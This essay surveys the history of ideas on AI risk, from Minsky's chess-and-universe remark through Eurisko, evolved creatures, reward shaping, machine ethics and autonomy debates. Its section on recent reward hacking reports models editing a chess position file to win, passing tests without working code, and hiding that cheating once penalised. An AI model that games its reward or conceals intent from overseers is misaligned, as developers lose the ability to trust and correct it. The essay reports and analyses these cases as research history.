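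### Chess and the resources of the universe

The afterword does not explain how an ordinary goal could lead a machine to do something drastic, but Minsky reportedly explained this about six years later. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, recalled a conversation from around 1990, when Minsky chaired his doctoral committee. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on molecular nanotechnology, had been worried about AI since the late 1970s. Minsky pointed out that for an infant, learning a language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. Similarly, he said, turning the resources of the universe into computers could be a subgoal for a machine trying to play perfect chess.

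Drexler recorded only the remark, but the reasoning behind it is fairly easy to reconstruct. To play perfectly, a machine has to know how the game would end from any position it might face. Chess has roughly 10⁴⁴ legal positions, far too many for any existing computer to check, but more computers could check more of them. A machine that chose all its actions by their effect on its chess would therefore have a reason to acquire more computers, and then the metal and energy to build still more. Its goal would give it no reason to stop or to leave anything for anyone else. These subgoals derive from the programmer's goal, as Samuel had said, but they would still be disastrous.

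The conclusion assumes that the machine knows about the world beyond the board, can act in it, and has no other goal or limit on resources that would hold it back. The chess programs of 1990 did not meet these conditions, since they could only choose among legal moves. The conclusion also depends on the goal being "perfect" play. A machine that only had to beat a club player would have much less use for extra hardware, although the hardware might still make a win slightly more certain.

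If Minsky said this, he had the central idea behind instrumental subgoals well before it became a standard argument about AI. The evidence is Drexler's memory, written down about 25 years later. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, again recalled discussing AI safety with Minsky around 1990, but this is not independent support because it comes from the same person. Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook attributes a similar remark to Minsky, about a program that takes over the Earth's resources to help solve the Riemann hypothesis, but gives no date for it. Minsky encouraged Drexler to write up his own ideas for managing untrustworthy AI systems, but Drexler put it off for decades, so people in the 1990s could not read about this conversation.

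### Programs that scored well in the wrong way

By the time Minsky wrote his afterword, a program at Stanford had provided a real example. In 1983, Lenat's *EURISKO* described a program that looked for new concepts in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and games, and for new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Eurisko stored each concept or heuristic as a record with labelled slots. One slot gave its "Worth", a number from 0 to 1,000 that went up or down with experience, and another named its creator. At first, according to Johnson, a journalist, every creator slot contained Lenat's name. As Eurisko ran, more and more of them contained the names of heuristics that had produced new entries.

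One of the first heuristics that Eurisko produced, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. He monitored it and found that whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing. Lenat found this kind of behavior unusually hard to prevent, because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code and could have altered any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rules could not modify it.

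Lenat wanted useful heuristics, and he used Worth to measure usefulness and a list of discoverers to assign credit. H59 got credit by appearing on the list for discoveries it had not made. Eurisko produced many variations on its rules and favoured those that scored well, so a variation that happened to claim undeserved credit would gain influence without understanding the scoring system or intending to deceive anyone. Another heuristic recommended eliminating every heuristic the machine had produced. By luck, it was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated, which ended the problem.

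Exploiting rules in this way also made Eurisko famous. Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national tournament of the Traveller wargame, in which each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. The program ran for about 1,300 hours of computer time. Lenat checked its results every twelve hours or so, removed the heuristics he considered bad, and later gave himself about 60% of the credit. Most other players entered about 20 large, powerful ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, mostly slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. In a typical first exchange it lost about 15 ships and destroyed about 5, which left the opponent with 15 ships against its 81. It won the 1981 tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and it won again in 1982 with a quite different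 fleet.

Many of the fleet's strengths came from loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Whether such behaviour counts as a failure depends on what people want the score for. Lenat admitted that most of this had little application to real warships, but he didn't mind, because he wanted to win a tournament. A navy that had used the same rules to plan real ships would have bought a very bad fleet, much as Wiener had feared.

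Simulated evolution had similar results. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims presents a video of animal-like creatures made of jointed blocks, including outtakes of the "unexpected methods of cheating" he discovered. In these experiments, which he published in 1994, a computer evolved both the creatures' bodies and the circuits that moved them. It typically tested 300 creatures at a time for perhaps ten simulated seconds each. The top fifth survived, and altered or combined copies of them replaced the rest. After 50 to 100 generations, some creatures could swim like snakes or crawl like inchworms.

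Sims scored walking creatures by their speed over the ground, and a tall creature could move quickly just by falling over. He dealt with this by letting each creature collapse, with its muscles switched off, before he started timing it. Other creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics. Some moved by hitting themselves with their own paddles, which would be impossible if the simulation had conserved momentum. In contests to control a cube, some creatures grew very tall and fell on it before their opponents arrived. Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug of this kind, but he did not report how often they did, so his account shows only that such exploits occur.

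These failures need different fixes. The creatures that fell over did move quickly, and the fault was in using speed as a measure of walking. The creatures with paddles would have had a reasonable score in a correct simulation, and the fault was in the simulated physics. A real robot could also fall over to gain speed, but it could not propel itself by violating conservation of momentum.

The example that most influenced theory comes from Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. The program learned from rewards, but a beginner would almost never reach such a distant goal by chance. They therefore used shaping, a technique borrowed from animal training, in which the trainer also rewards steps in the right direction. In their first experiments,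 the program received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away, so it learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on every lap. Riding in circles also keeps a bicycle stable.

### Rewarding progress without rewarding circles

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell of Berkeley worked out how to reward progress without this side effect. Their paper, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, also mentions a robot soccer player that earned rewards for touching the ball. It learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

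Under their rule, the designer first chooses a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to every state according to how promising it looks. For the bicycle, a state nearer the goal might have a higher potential. When an action *a* takes the learner from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives the following extra reward:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. If γ is 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, and a reward two steps later for 81%. The learner gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses reward when it goes back.

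Suppose points A, B and C are progressively closer to the goal and have potentials of 0, 10 and 20. A rider starting at A can circle from A to B to C and back to A forever, or continue from C to the goal, where the reward is 50. The table compares a lap under a reward for progress alone with a lap under the potential-based rule, with γ = 0.9.

| Step | Reward for progress alone | Potential-based reward, F | F after discounting |
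|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A to B | 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| B to C | 10 | 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 |
| C to A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | 0.81 × −20 = −16.2 |
| **Discounted total** | **19** | | **0** |

When the rider is rewarded only for progress, the first lap is worth 19, and circling forever is worth about 70 once later laps are discounted. Suppose the last stretch from C to the goal also earns 10 for progress. Riding straight to the goal then yields 10, 10 and 60, or 67.6 after discounting, so the rider does better by circling.

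Under the potential-based rule, circling earns the rider nothing. The extra rewards on the direct route also add up to zero, if the potential is set to 0 when the ride ends. That leaves only the 50 points for reaching the goal, which come to 40.5 after discounting, so the rider does best by going there.

This works for any route, because the potential gained on entering a state cancels the potential lost on leaving it. If the learner starts in state *s₀* and continues indefinitely, the discounted extra rewards always add up to −Φ(s₀). That total depends on where the learner starts, not on what it does next, so it cannot make one course of action better than another. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if an extra reward based on the same information doesn't have this form, it will make the wrong behaviour look best in some environment.

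The rule keeps the hints from distorting the original reward, but it can't show that the original reward was right. If the 50 points were attached to the wrong destination, well-chosen hints would only help the rider learn to go there sooner. The rule would not have helped with H59 or the creatures that fell over, because in both cases the flaw was in the main score.

### Working backwards from behaviour to rewards

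Russell had suggested a different approach in 1998, in a short conference paper called *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone specifies a reward and a program finds the behaviour that earns the most of it. Russell proposed studying the reverse problem, which he called inverse reinforcement learning. The task is to find the reward an agent is trying to maximise, given a record of how it behaves, what it senses and how its environment works.

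Russell's main examples were animals and people. Scientists who used reinforcement learning to model foraging bees had assumed that the reward was nectar. But a bee might also care about the length of the flight, the wind or the risk from predators. Russell thought researchers should use the bee's behaviour to work out how much each factor mattered, instead of guessing.

Suppose, for instance, that a bee chooses a flower 10 metres away with 2 units of nectar over one 50 metres away with 5 units. This would be a mistake if only nectar mattered. But if each metre of flight lowers a flower's value to the bee by *c* units, the choice makes sense when 2 − 10*c* is greater than 5 − 50*c*, which means *c* is greater than 0.075. A researcher who watched the bee make many such choices could narrow down *c*.

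Inferring a reward from behaviour is difficult because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If every outcome earned zero, for example, any behaviour would be optimal. Under the shaping rule, adding a potential-based reward never changes the best course of action, so an observer who watches a perfect cyclist ride to the goal can't tell whether the cyclist is also earning such rewards on the way. In 2000 Ng and Russell published methods for choosing among the possible rewards, partly by preferring those under which the observed behaviour was clearly better than the alternatives.

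Inverse reinforcement learning could help with the problem of self-deception that Minsky raised, because it doesn't depend on people's ability to state their wishes. But it usually assumes that a person's actions serve a single reward reasonably well, which is close to the picture of the mind that Minsky rejected. Someone who keeps smoking while trying to give up, for example, may not be maximising a single reward. Asking a machine to infer what people want also resembles asking the genie what to wish for, a temptation Minsky had warned about. In 1998 Russell presented the idea mainly as a way of understanding behaviour, and years later he turned it into a proposal for controlling powerful machines.

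### Why the examples and the argument stayed apart

Nobody seems to have combined Minsky's argument with these experiments in print at the time. Lenat's account of H59 came out the year before Minsky's afterword, but Minsky illustrated the risks with Faust and HAL. Lenat treated H59 as a strange bug. Sims thought letting creatures find the errors in a simulator was a lazy and often amusing way to debug it. Ng, Harada and Russell came closest to a general account, because they recognised that the cyclist and the soccer player had gone wrong for the same reason and found a remedy. They wanted to help programs learn faster, and did not discuss what might happen if a much more capable machine had a badly chosen reward.

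The researchers could stop their programs, find out what had happened and try again, losing only some computer time. Only Eurisko could change the code that evaluated it, and Lenat could still prevent it from changing part of that code. These cases therefore provide little evidence for Minsky's ultimate risk, in which machines become powerful enough to put their goals ahead of ours.

They are much better evidence for his warning about the choice of means. They show that a program can defeat its maker's purpose without malice or any understanding of that purpose, as long as it tries enough possibilities and keeps whatever scores well. Even very weak programs can do this. Minsky's examples from fiction had mostly involved powerful machines, so readers could easily have concluded that the problem lay in the distant future.

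### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call this behaviour "reward hacking" or "specification gaming", and it is a familiar problem in training language models. Developers often train a model with a reward estimated from people's choices between pairs of answers. This method is related to Russell's 1998 proposal and has its own weaknesses. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it had become too flattering, and the company partly blamed a new reward based on users' approval.

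Better models have also found more elaborate ways to score well. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, asked several models to win against a strong chess program, and some of them edited the file that recorded the position of the pieces. The same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model in training had learned to pass programming tests without writing working code. They could tell because the model often wrote out its plan first. When they penalised the model for writing such plans, it kept cheating but mostly stopped mentioning it. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, found that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seemed to mainly be trying to learn how the scoring worked.

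## Could moral rules be written into a machine?

Lenat and Sims corrected their programs after something went wrong, usually by changing the score or closing a loophole. Other writers hoped to prevent trouble by giving machines moral rules that would apply to every task. This raised the questions of what the rules should be and how a program could follow them.

### Waldrop's call for machine ethics

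In "A Question of Responsibility" (*AI Magazine*, vol. 8, no. 1, 1987), Mitchell Waldrop argued that intelligent machines will embody values, assumptions and purposes whether or not their programmers intend it. If a program that assigns hospital beds favours patients who are likely to leave soon, for example, the hospital will treat more people each month but keep the chronically ill waiting. The programmer may have thought only about efficiency, but has still taken a position on whose treatment matters more. Waldrop concluded that people should choose such values deliberately, and suggested that they needed "a theory and practice of machine ethics".

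The first part of this argument applies to any tool. The timing of a traffic light, for example, reflects a view about whether drivers or pedestrians should wait. An intelligent machine differs because it will apply its priorities to situations that nobody considered when setting them.

Waldrop pointed to Carbonell's work on hierarchies of goals as a possible method. These hierarchies had let one program reason like a conservative or a liberal. A programmer could place ethical goals near the top of such a hierarchy. A sales program that ranked honesty above making a sale would reject any plan that involved lying to a customer.

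Waldrop thought this might well be possible, and he rightly expected the hard part to be formulating precisely what the ethical concepts ought to be. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether the sales program is being dishonest if it doesn't mention a cheaper rival product, and the hierarchy doesn't help with that decision. A strict ranking also creates a problem, because the higher goal wins however little is at stake. For example, a robot ambulance that ranked avoiding any risk to pedestrians above everything else would never drive to an emergency.

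He saw some value in the difficulty. He compared a computer to the proverbial Martian, to whom people have to explain themselves from the beginning, and wrote that doing so might help them understand their own ideas of right and wrong better. This could be true even if nobody ever built an ethical machine.

### Asimov's laws as a specification

Roger Clarke, an Australian information systems specialist, examined the most famous set of rules in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke 1993), a two-part article that *IEEE Computer* completed in January 1994. He treated Asimov's stories as a long thought experiment about a design. A story can show that an instruction has two meanings or that two instructions conflict, though it can't show how a real robot would behave. Clarke sorted the stories by the kind of problem they exposed.

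Many of the problems came from ordinary words. In one story, a man tells a robot to pull a bar towards it "firmly". The robot is much stronger than he is, so it bends the bar and ruins the controls of an experimental spaceship. In another, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people what they want to hear instead of the truth. Even the meaning of "human being" is uncertain, because whoever programs the definition can leave some people out, perhaps by their accent or the colour of their skin. The robot could then injure them without breaking the First Law.

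Even with better definitions, a robot would need judgement to apply Asimov's laws. In his first robot story, the robot Robbie snatches a little girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Read literally, the First Law forbids both the injury he causes and the one he would allow by standing still. Robbie has to compare the two, and in most real cases he would also have to guess how likely each injury was. The laws also don't explain what a robot should do if a child gives it an order, or if someone threatens to kill himself unless the robot attacks someone else. Asimov's later robots sometimes just counted lives, on the grounds that weighing people's talents or usefulness would take so long that the robot would never act.

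The laws can also leave a robot with no way to choose. Clarke cited the robot in "Runaround", which is trapped between the Second Law and the Third. Even a single law can cause deadlock if two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one. A designer could let the robot choose at random, but people would then have given it authority to make arbitrary decisions about their lives. Clarke also noted that a burglar could disable a robot guard simply by ordering it to do nothing until it hears its name.

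Clarke also worried about how anyone would change the rules later. People's values change, and a society might come to want protection for animals, which the Three Laws ignore. But a machine's values would mostly be scattered through the system, like the tendency of the chess program Dennett described to bring its queen out early, so nobody could simply replace them. Clarke was thinking of large conventional programs, but his point applies much more strongly to neural networks.

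In 1985 Asimov added a "Zeroth Law", which put the good of humanity above that of any individual. Clarke worked out what other laws the robots in the stories would need to behave as they did, and arrived at the following set. Each law gives way to those above it, except the last, which he left unnumbered.

| Law | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Meta-Law | Act only if the laws govern the action |
| Zero | Do not injure humanity, or let it come to harm through inaction |
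| One | Do not injure a human being, or let one come to harm through inaction |
| Two | Obey human beings, and after them any robot placed in charge |
| Three | Protect any robot placed in charge, and after that oneself |
| Four | Perform the duties one was programmed for |
| Procreation Law | Take no part in making a robot that the laws do not govern |

Most of the added laws fill obvious gaps. Without Law Four, for instance, a robot would do nothing useful until somebody gave it an order, and without the Procreation Law, it could build another robot to do what it was not allowed to do itself. But the added laws also contain new terms to define and create new conflicts to settle. The Zeroth Law is the clearest case, because a robot that follows it has to decide what is good for humanity. In Asimov's later novels, the robots conclude that they are the best judges of what is good for people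 and begin to manipulate them for their own good.

Clarke concluded that Asimov's stories had disproved the idea they began with, and that no set of rules could reliably constrain robots. He thought a real code would have to come out of a political process, which would probably produce "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program. He found the laws more useful as a list of questions for the people who design and regulate machines, such as whose interests a system should serve and who should check that it works. Moravec later drew up laws for whole companies run by robots, which raise different problems of control.

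The stories don't support such a general verdict, because the failures of a plot device are weak evidence about rules designed to work. In 1998 a contributor to the Extropians list made this point more bluntly in *AI Prime Directive*, writing that nobody had ever taken Asimov's laws seriously, "least of all Isaac". That went too far, since Joseph Engelberger, who built the first industrial robot, traced his interest in robots to reading Asimov as a teenager. "Reliably" is also a high standard, since criminal law doesn't reliably prevent crime and people still find it worth having.

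Clarke's argument about judgement does not depend on the stories, however. A general rule cannot list every case it covers, so something has to decide whether a new case falls under it. The theologian Michael LaChat had raised the same difficulty about machines in 1986. A rule may guide a machine well if the machine has good judgement, but adding more rules to a machine that lacks it gives it more to misjudge.

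### A planner that avoids damage

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington tried to avoid the need for judgement by making the rules much narrower. In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), subtitled "a call to arms", they warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. They were building "softbots", programs that carried out a user's requests by issuing commands to a computer system. In one of their examples, a softbot told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable documents. In the other, a construction robot fills a pothole and leaves its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway.

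In both cases the machine achieves its goal but wrongly changes other things along the way. A better goal could prevent this on its own only if it listed everything that should stay the same.

One solution would be to score every possible outcome, taking any damage into account, and have the machine look for the plan with the best score. Weld and Etzioni thought this would usually be too slow, because in the worst case the planner has to examine every plan to find the best one. They wanted a planner that could stop at the first plan that reached the goal without breaking certain constraints.

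The stricter kind of constraint is called dont-disturb. The user writes a logical sentence, C, describing something the softbot must not upset. Let W₀ be the state of the world at the start and Wⱼ its state after step *j* of the plan. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, at every step and for every way θ of filling in the variables in C:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the sentence on the right is true in the state on the left. So whatever was true at the start must still be true after each step. For example, if C states that nobody else can read Al Gore's files, the softbot must not make any of them readable to others, but it doesn't have to fix any that already are.

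This makes the constraints easier to combine than Asimov's laws. A softbot can obey any number of them at once by doing nothing, because inaction leaves everything as it was. It can therefore never be in Robbie's position, where every choice breaks the rule. However, the constraint covers only the first half of the First Law, which forbids causing harm.

In the disk example, the user wants to protect any file without a backup on tape, and writes:

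dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

The symbol ∨ means "or", so for every *f*, either *f* is on tape or *f* is still a file. Suppose the planner considers a command to delete a document called paper.tex, after which paper.tex would no longer be a file. Before adding the command to the plan, the planner compares this effect with the constraint and finds that the two conflict if paper.tex is not on tape. It then has four possible responses.

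| Response | When the planner can use it | Deleting paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | No, because paper.tex exists |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under a condition that the planner can prevent | No, because deleting a file always removes it |
| Evade | The planner can satisfy the constraint in another way | Yes, by copying paper.tex to tape |
| Refuse | Always | Yes, by leaving out the command and looking for another way to free space |

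If the planner chooses to evade, it adds copying the file to tape as a subgoal, and the finished plan does this before deleting the original. If there is no tape drive and no other way to free enough space, the softbot does not carry out the user's request. Confronting would be useful, for instance, when a robot must move a briefcase but not the papers inside it, since the robot can take the papers out first.

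Each check is quick, and its running time grows with the number of effects an action has multiplied by the size of the constraints. The total search time is harder to predict, because ruling out some actions can shorten the search or force the planner to look much further for a safe plan. In some cases the search may never stop.

The second kind of constraint, restore, is for things that the softbot may disturb as long as it puts them back. If G is the user's goal and Wₙ is the state at the end of the plan, then restore(C) requires that:

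if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

Only the final state matters here, so a softbot that has to print a compressed file can uncompress it, print it and compress it again. The last part, in which ¬ means "not", makes an exception for changes that the goal itself requires. The planner first finds a safe way to reach the goal, then adds a cleanup goal for each thing it has disturbed, and drops any cleanup goals it cannot achieve. Safety therefore comes first, then the user's orders, then tidiness. In the road example, the planner would move the steamroller off the highway if someone had specified that the road should be clear.

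The planner may choose a method that makes a mess it cannot clean up, even when another method would have made no mess. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated. They thought this was because most actions in kitchens and computer systems are easy to reverse.

Their planner can guarantee only that a plan satisfies the constraints as written. The constraint in the disk example protects the existence of paper.tex but not its contents. If the softbot overwrote the document with an empty file, that would free as much space as deleting it, and paper.tex would still exist. The user could add a constraint to protect the contents of files, but would then need to make exceptions for files that are supposed to change. This is the same kind of failure as with the creatures that walked by falling over, but here the fault is in a prohibition instead of a score.

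Weld and Etzioni acknowledged other limits. They assumed that the softbot knows everything relevant about the world at the start, that each action has exactly the effects listed for it, and that nothing else changes while it works. None of this is true of a computer that many people share, let alone a highway. They also had no efficient way to handle resources that a task must use up. For example, making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but finding the plan that breaks the fewest might again require examining every plan.

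They considered extending the constraints to the second half of the First Law, so that a softbot would also stop other people from doing damage or clean up after them. They expected users to find this extremely annoying. The softbot would not know what other people were trying to do, and might tidy away work they hadn't finished. It might also refuse useful work so that it could spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

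Weld and Etzioni anticipated what AI safety researchers now call the problem of negative side effects by showing why it is not enough for a machine to achieve the goal it was given. Their definition of harm is less satisfactory. A softbot built to their design avoids disturbing anything the user has listed, but its constraints don't include the reasons those things matter. Weld and Etzioni themselves asked whether such constraints were the right way to represent harm.

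### Rules, consequences or virtues

James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, thought philosophers might already have better answers. In his workshop paper *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) dismissed Asimov's laws as "laws for slaves". Scientific American shows how unsuitable the laws are by citing Asimov's 1976 story "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies order a robot to take himself apart. The Second Law requires him to obey, and he can't defend himself without harming them. Gips wanted robots that behaved more like ethical equals, so he went through the main theories of how people ought to behave and asked what a programmer would need for each.

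On a consequentialist theory, the best action is the one that leads to the best situation. The robot would have to describe the present situation, generate possible actions, predict the results and score them. Gips wrote the score as a sum:

Σ *wᵢpᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the amount of pleasure, happiness or other good that person *i* would get, and *wᵢ* is how much that person counts. Much of the moral disagreement is then about the weights. Suppose a household robot can play music loudly, which gives its owner 10 and each of two neighbours −4, or quietly, which gives the owner 5 and the neighbours 0. If everyone counts equally, quiet music wins by 5 to 2. If each neighbour counts half as much as the owner, loud music wins by 6 to 5.

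A utilitarian would insist on weighting everyone's happiness equally, but Gips noted that other people would give more weight to the badly off or to their own families. Someone also has to decide whose happiness counts, and whether to include animals, foetuses or robots. He thought the greatest difficulty was measurement. The formula is easy to calculate once the numbers exist, but nobody knows how to put one person's happiness on the same scale as another's.

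In deontological theories, some actions are right or wrong in themselves. Gips used ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "Don't deceive" and "Keep your promise". Gips considered this approach more promising for a computer, but the rules can conflict, as when keeping a promise would cause someone pain. One answer, from the philosopher W. D. Ross, is to treat each rule as a duty that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Gert held that a person may break a rule if an impartial, rational person could advocate publicly allowing it. Gips called this reasonable but tough to implement. A programmer would first have to give the computer the judgment of an impartial, rational person, and a computer with that judgment would have little need for the ten rules.

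Virtue theories are about what sort of person to be. Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, so good character comes more from practice than from theory. Gips thought this suited neural networks, which also learn by training. I. J. Good had similarly suggested in 1982 that a machine might work out ethical theories from examples of conduct that people called ethical. Learning from examples avoids having to write everything down, but the machine will learn its teachers' prejudices along with their virtues, and it's difficult to check what it has learned.

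Few people followed this suggestion directly. Almost three decades later, Bench-Capon's *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* found many agents built on rules or consequences, but not many built on virtue ethics. One likely reason is that rules and scores are easier to write into a conventional program than a virtue such as courage, which does not correspond to any particular line of code.

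Gips mostly raised questions rather than proposing a design. He had very little to build on in 1991, when the first working system he had heard of, by Jack Adams-Webber and Kenneth Ford, was presented at the same workshop. He wondered whether an engineer should follow Mother Teresa around and ask her to explain each decision, as builders of expert systems did with doctors. He also noticed that a robot, unlike almost any human, could follow a demanding moral theory at all times. A utilitarian robot, for example, would never buy a cinema ticket if the money could vaccinate a child. Gips imagined a philanthropist releasing thousands of such robots to help people, and asked whether we would like the results. He also suggested a more modest alternative, a program that would advise people and explain its reasons.

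Like Waldrop, he hoped that trying to program ethics would show philosophers where their theories were vague. The attempt had already done so to some extent. Gert's test for exceptions leaves a lot to the reader, which becomes clear only when someone tries to turn it into a procedure.

### Robots that cooperate because it pays

Peter Danielson, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, asked instead whether a machine with no moral feelings might have reason to adopt a moral rule. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he built simple software players, which he called moral robots, and entered them in tournaments against amoral competitors. He sided with the philosopher David Gauthier, who had argued that self-interested people can rationally accept moral limits on their actions.

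The main test was the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The usual illustrative payoffs are as follows, with the left player's score first in each pair.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, although both could have had 3 by cooperating.

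Danielson changed the situation by letting players find out about each other's principles before they chose, so a player could make its own choice depend on the other's. A conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it and defects against everyone else. A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only when it must to win the other's cooperation, so it takes advantage of anyone who would cooperate regardless.

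The next table applies the payoffs above to these players and to two simpler ones, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Each row gives one player's scores against all four types, including its own.

| Player | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against conditional | Against reciprocal | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
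| Always defect | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The conditional cooperator beats the player that always defects, even though it never exploits anyone. It scores 2 points less against the unconditional cooperator, but 2 points more against each of the conditional and reciprocal cooperators, which cooperate in return. If unconditional cooperators outnumber the other two kinds combined, the player that always defects wins instead.

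It also depends on players being able to tell what the others will do. A defector that could pass as a conditional cooperator would collect 5 points from every player it fooled. Danielson's assumption is more realistic for programs than for humans, because a program can in principle publish its own code. Even then, somebody has to check that the program is running the code it published.

In *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, Philipps (1994) simulated similar players from a lawyer's point of view. He used the Prisoner's Dilemma to represent contracts, where each side is tempted to break its word, and the game of Chicken to represent competitive situations. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the worst result for both is that neither swerves. A player that answers defection with defection will crash into anyone who never swerves, so a rule that works well for contracts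 can be disastrous in Chicken.

Danielson's tournaments are good evidence that a self-interested machine can gain by binding itself to a rule, but it is much less clear that the rule deserves to be called moral. The most successful player in the table exploits the most trusting one, and Danielson himself titled a chapter "A Moral Monster?". Cooperation is also not always good for people outside the game. In the story behind the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperators are two suspects who keep quiet about a crime, and companies that agree to fix prices cooperate in the same sense.

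Another difficulty is that players keep their bargains because others can reward or punish them. A baby or an animal has nothing to offer and no way to retaliate, so a reciprocal cooperator has no reason to treat it well. People would be in the same position if machines became so powerful that human cooperation made no difference to them. Bargaining does not supply moral rules in these cases, where they are most needed.

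Later researchers have also built morality directly into the players' rewards. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes learning agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games and are rewarded for following a norm, for good consequences or for displaying a virtue, much as in Gips's scheme. This can produce players that are kind to those who can't return the kindness, but Waldrop's difficulty returns because the designer has to define the rewards.

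### Written principles for language models

Machine ethics became a small research field in the 2000s. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) discussed the objection that ethics "has not been completely codified" and urged AI researchers to respect ethicists' expertise. AI companies have since written long statements of principle for their models, although philosophers still disagree about ethics.

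Some of these documents rank their principles much as Asimov did. In September 2026 *THE Journal* reported that Microsoft had drafted a Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, which is close to what Weld and Etzioni's planner did when it refused an action. It must also accept being shut down, as Asimov's ranking of the Second Law above the Third would generally require. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions partly by who gave them, with OpenAI first, then the businesses that use its models, then individual users. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on judgement. It explains its principles and keeps only a short list of absolute prohibitions, so it partly resembles the virtue approach that Gips described.

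These documents can use words such as "harm" and "honest" without defining them in logic, because a language model has learned from enormous amounts of text how people use them. A current model would be very unlikely to misunderstand "firmly" in the way Asimov's robot did. Clarke's objection about ambiguous language is therefore much weaker now. Principles can still conflict, so the companies rank some of them and leave the rest to the model's judgement, which Clarke had said any set of rules would require.

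But a company can't enforce such a document the way Weld and Etzioni enforced a constraint. Their planner checked every action before adding it to a plan, and within its simplified world it could not produce a plan that broke a rule. Companies mainly use written principles to guide a model's training, which makes some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. A model can interpret a principle correctly and still violate it, so developers have to test how closely their models follow the principles. As of September 2026, Microsoft had not yet used its draft to train a model.

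## When should a machine be allowed to decide alone, and who answers for it?

If rules cannot guarantee how a machine will behave, people have to settle which decisions it may make without their approval. Weizenbaum had argued that people should keep some decisions for themselves even if a machine would decide correctly. In the mid-1980s other researchers raised the more practical objection that nobody could find out beforehand whether a machine would make the most dangerous decisions correctly.

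### Automated launch and the Strategic Computing programme

AI researchers worried most about the decision to fire nuclear missiles. Under a policy called launch on warning, a country fires as soon as its sensors report an attack, before the incoming missiles can destroy its own. By 1984 NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had missiles in Europe within eight minutes' flight of their targets. That year Henry Thompson, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, warned that this was increasing the pressure to automate the decision. He did so in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an article he wrote for *The Scotsman* with a local group called Computing and Social Responsibility. He thought planners were strongly attracted to the argument that a computer would have to decide because no person could judge so much ambiguous evidence in so little time. He considered the argument faulty because it assumes that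 a computer can.

In October 1983 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, announced Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about $600 million for its first five years. DARPA wanted a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. None of these would launch nuclear weapons. But in the plan DARPA also discussed missile defence, where it expected people to rely almost completely on automated systems because there would be so little time to react.

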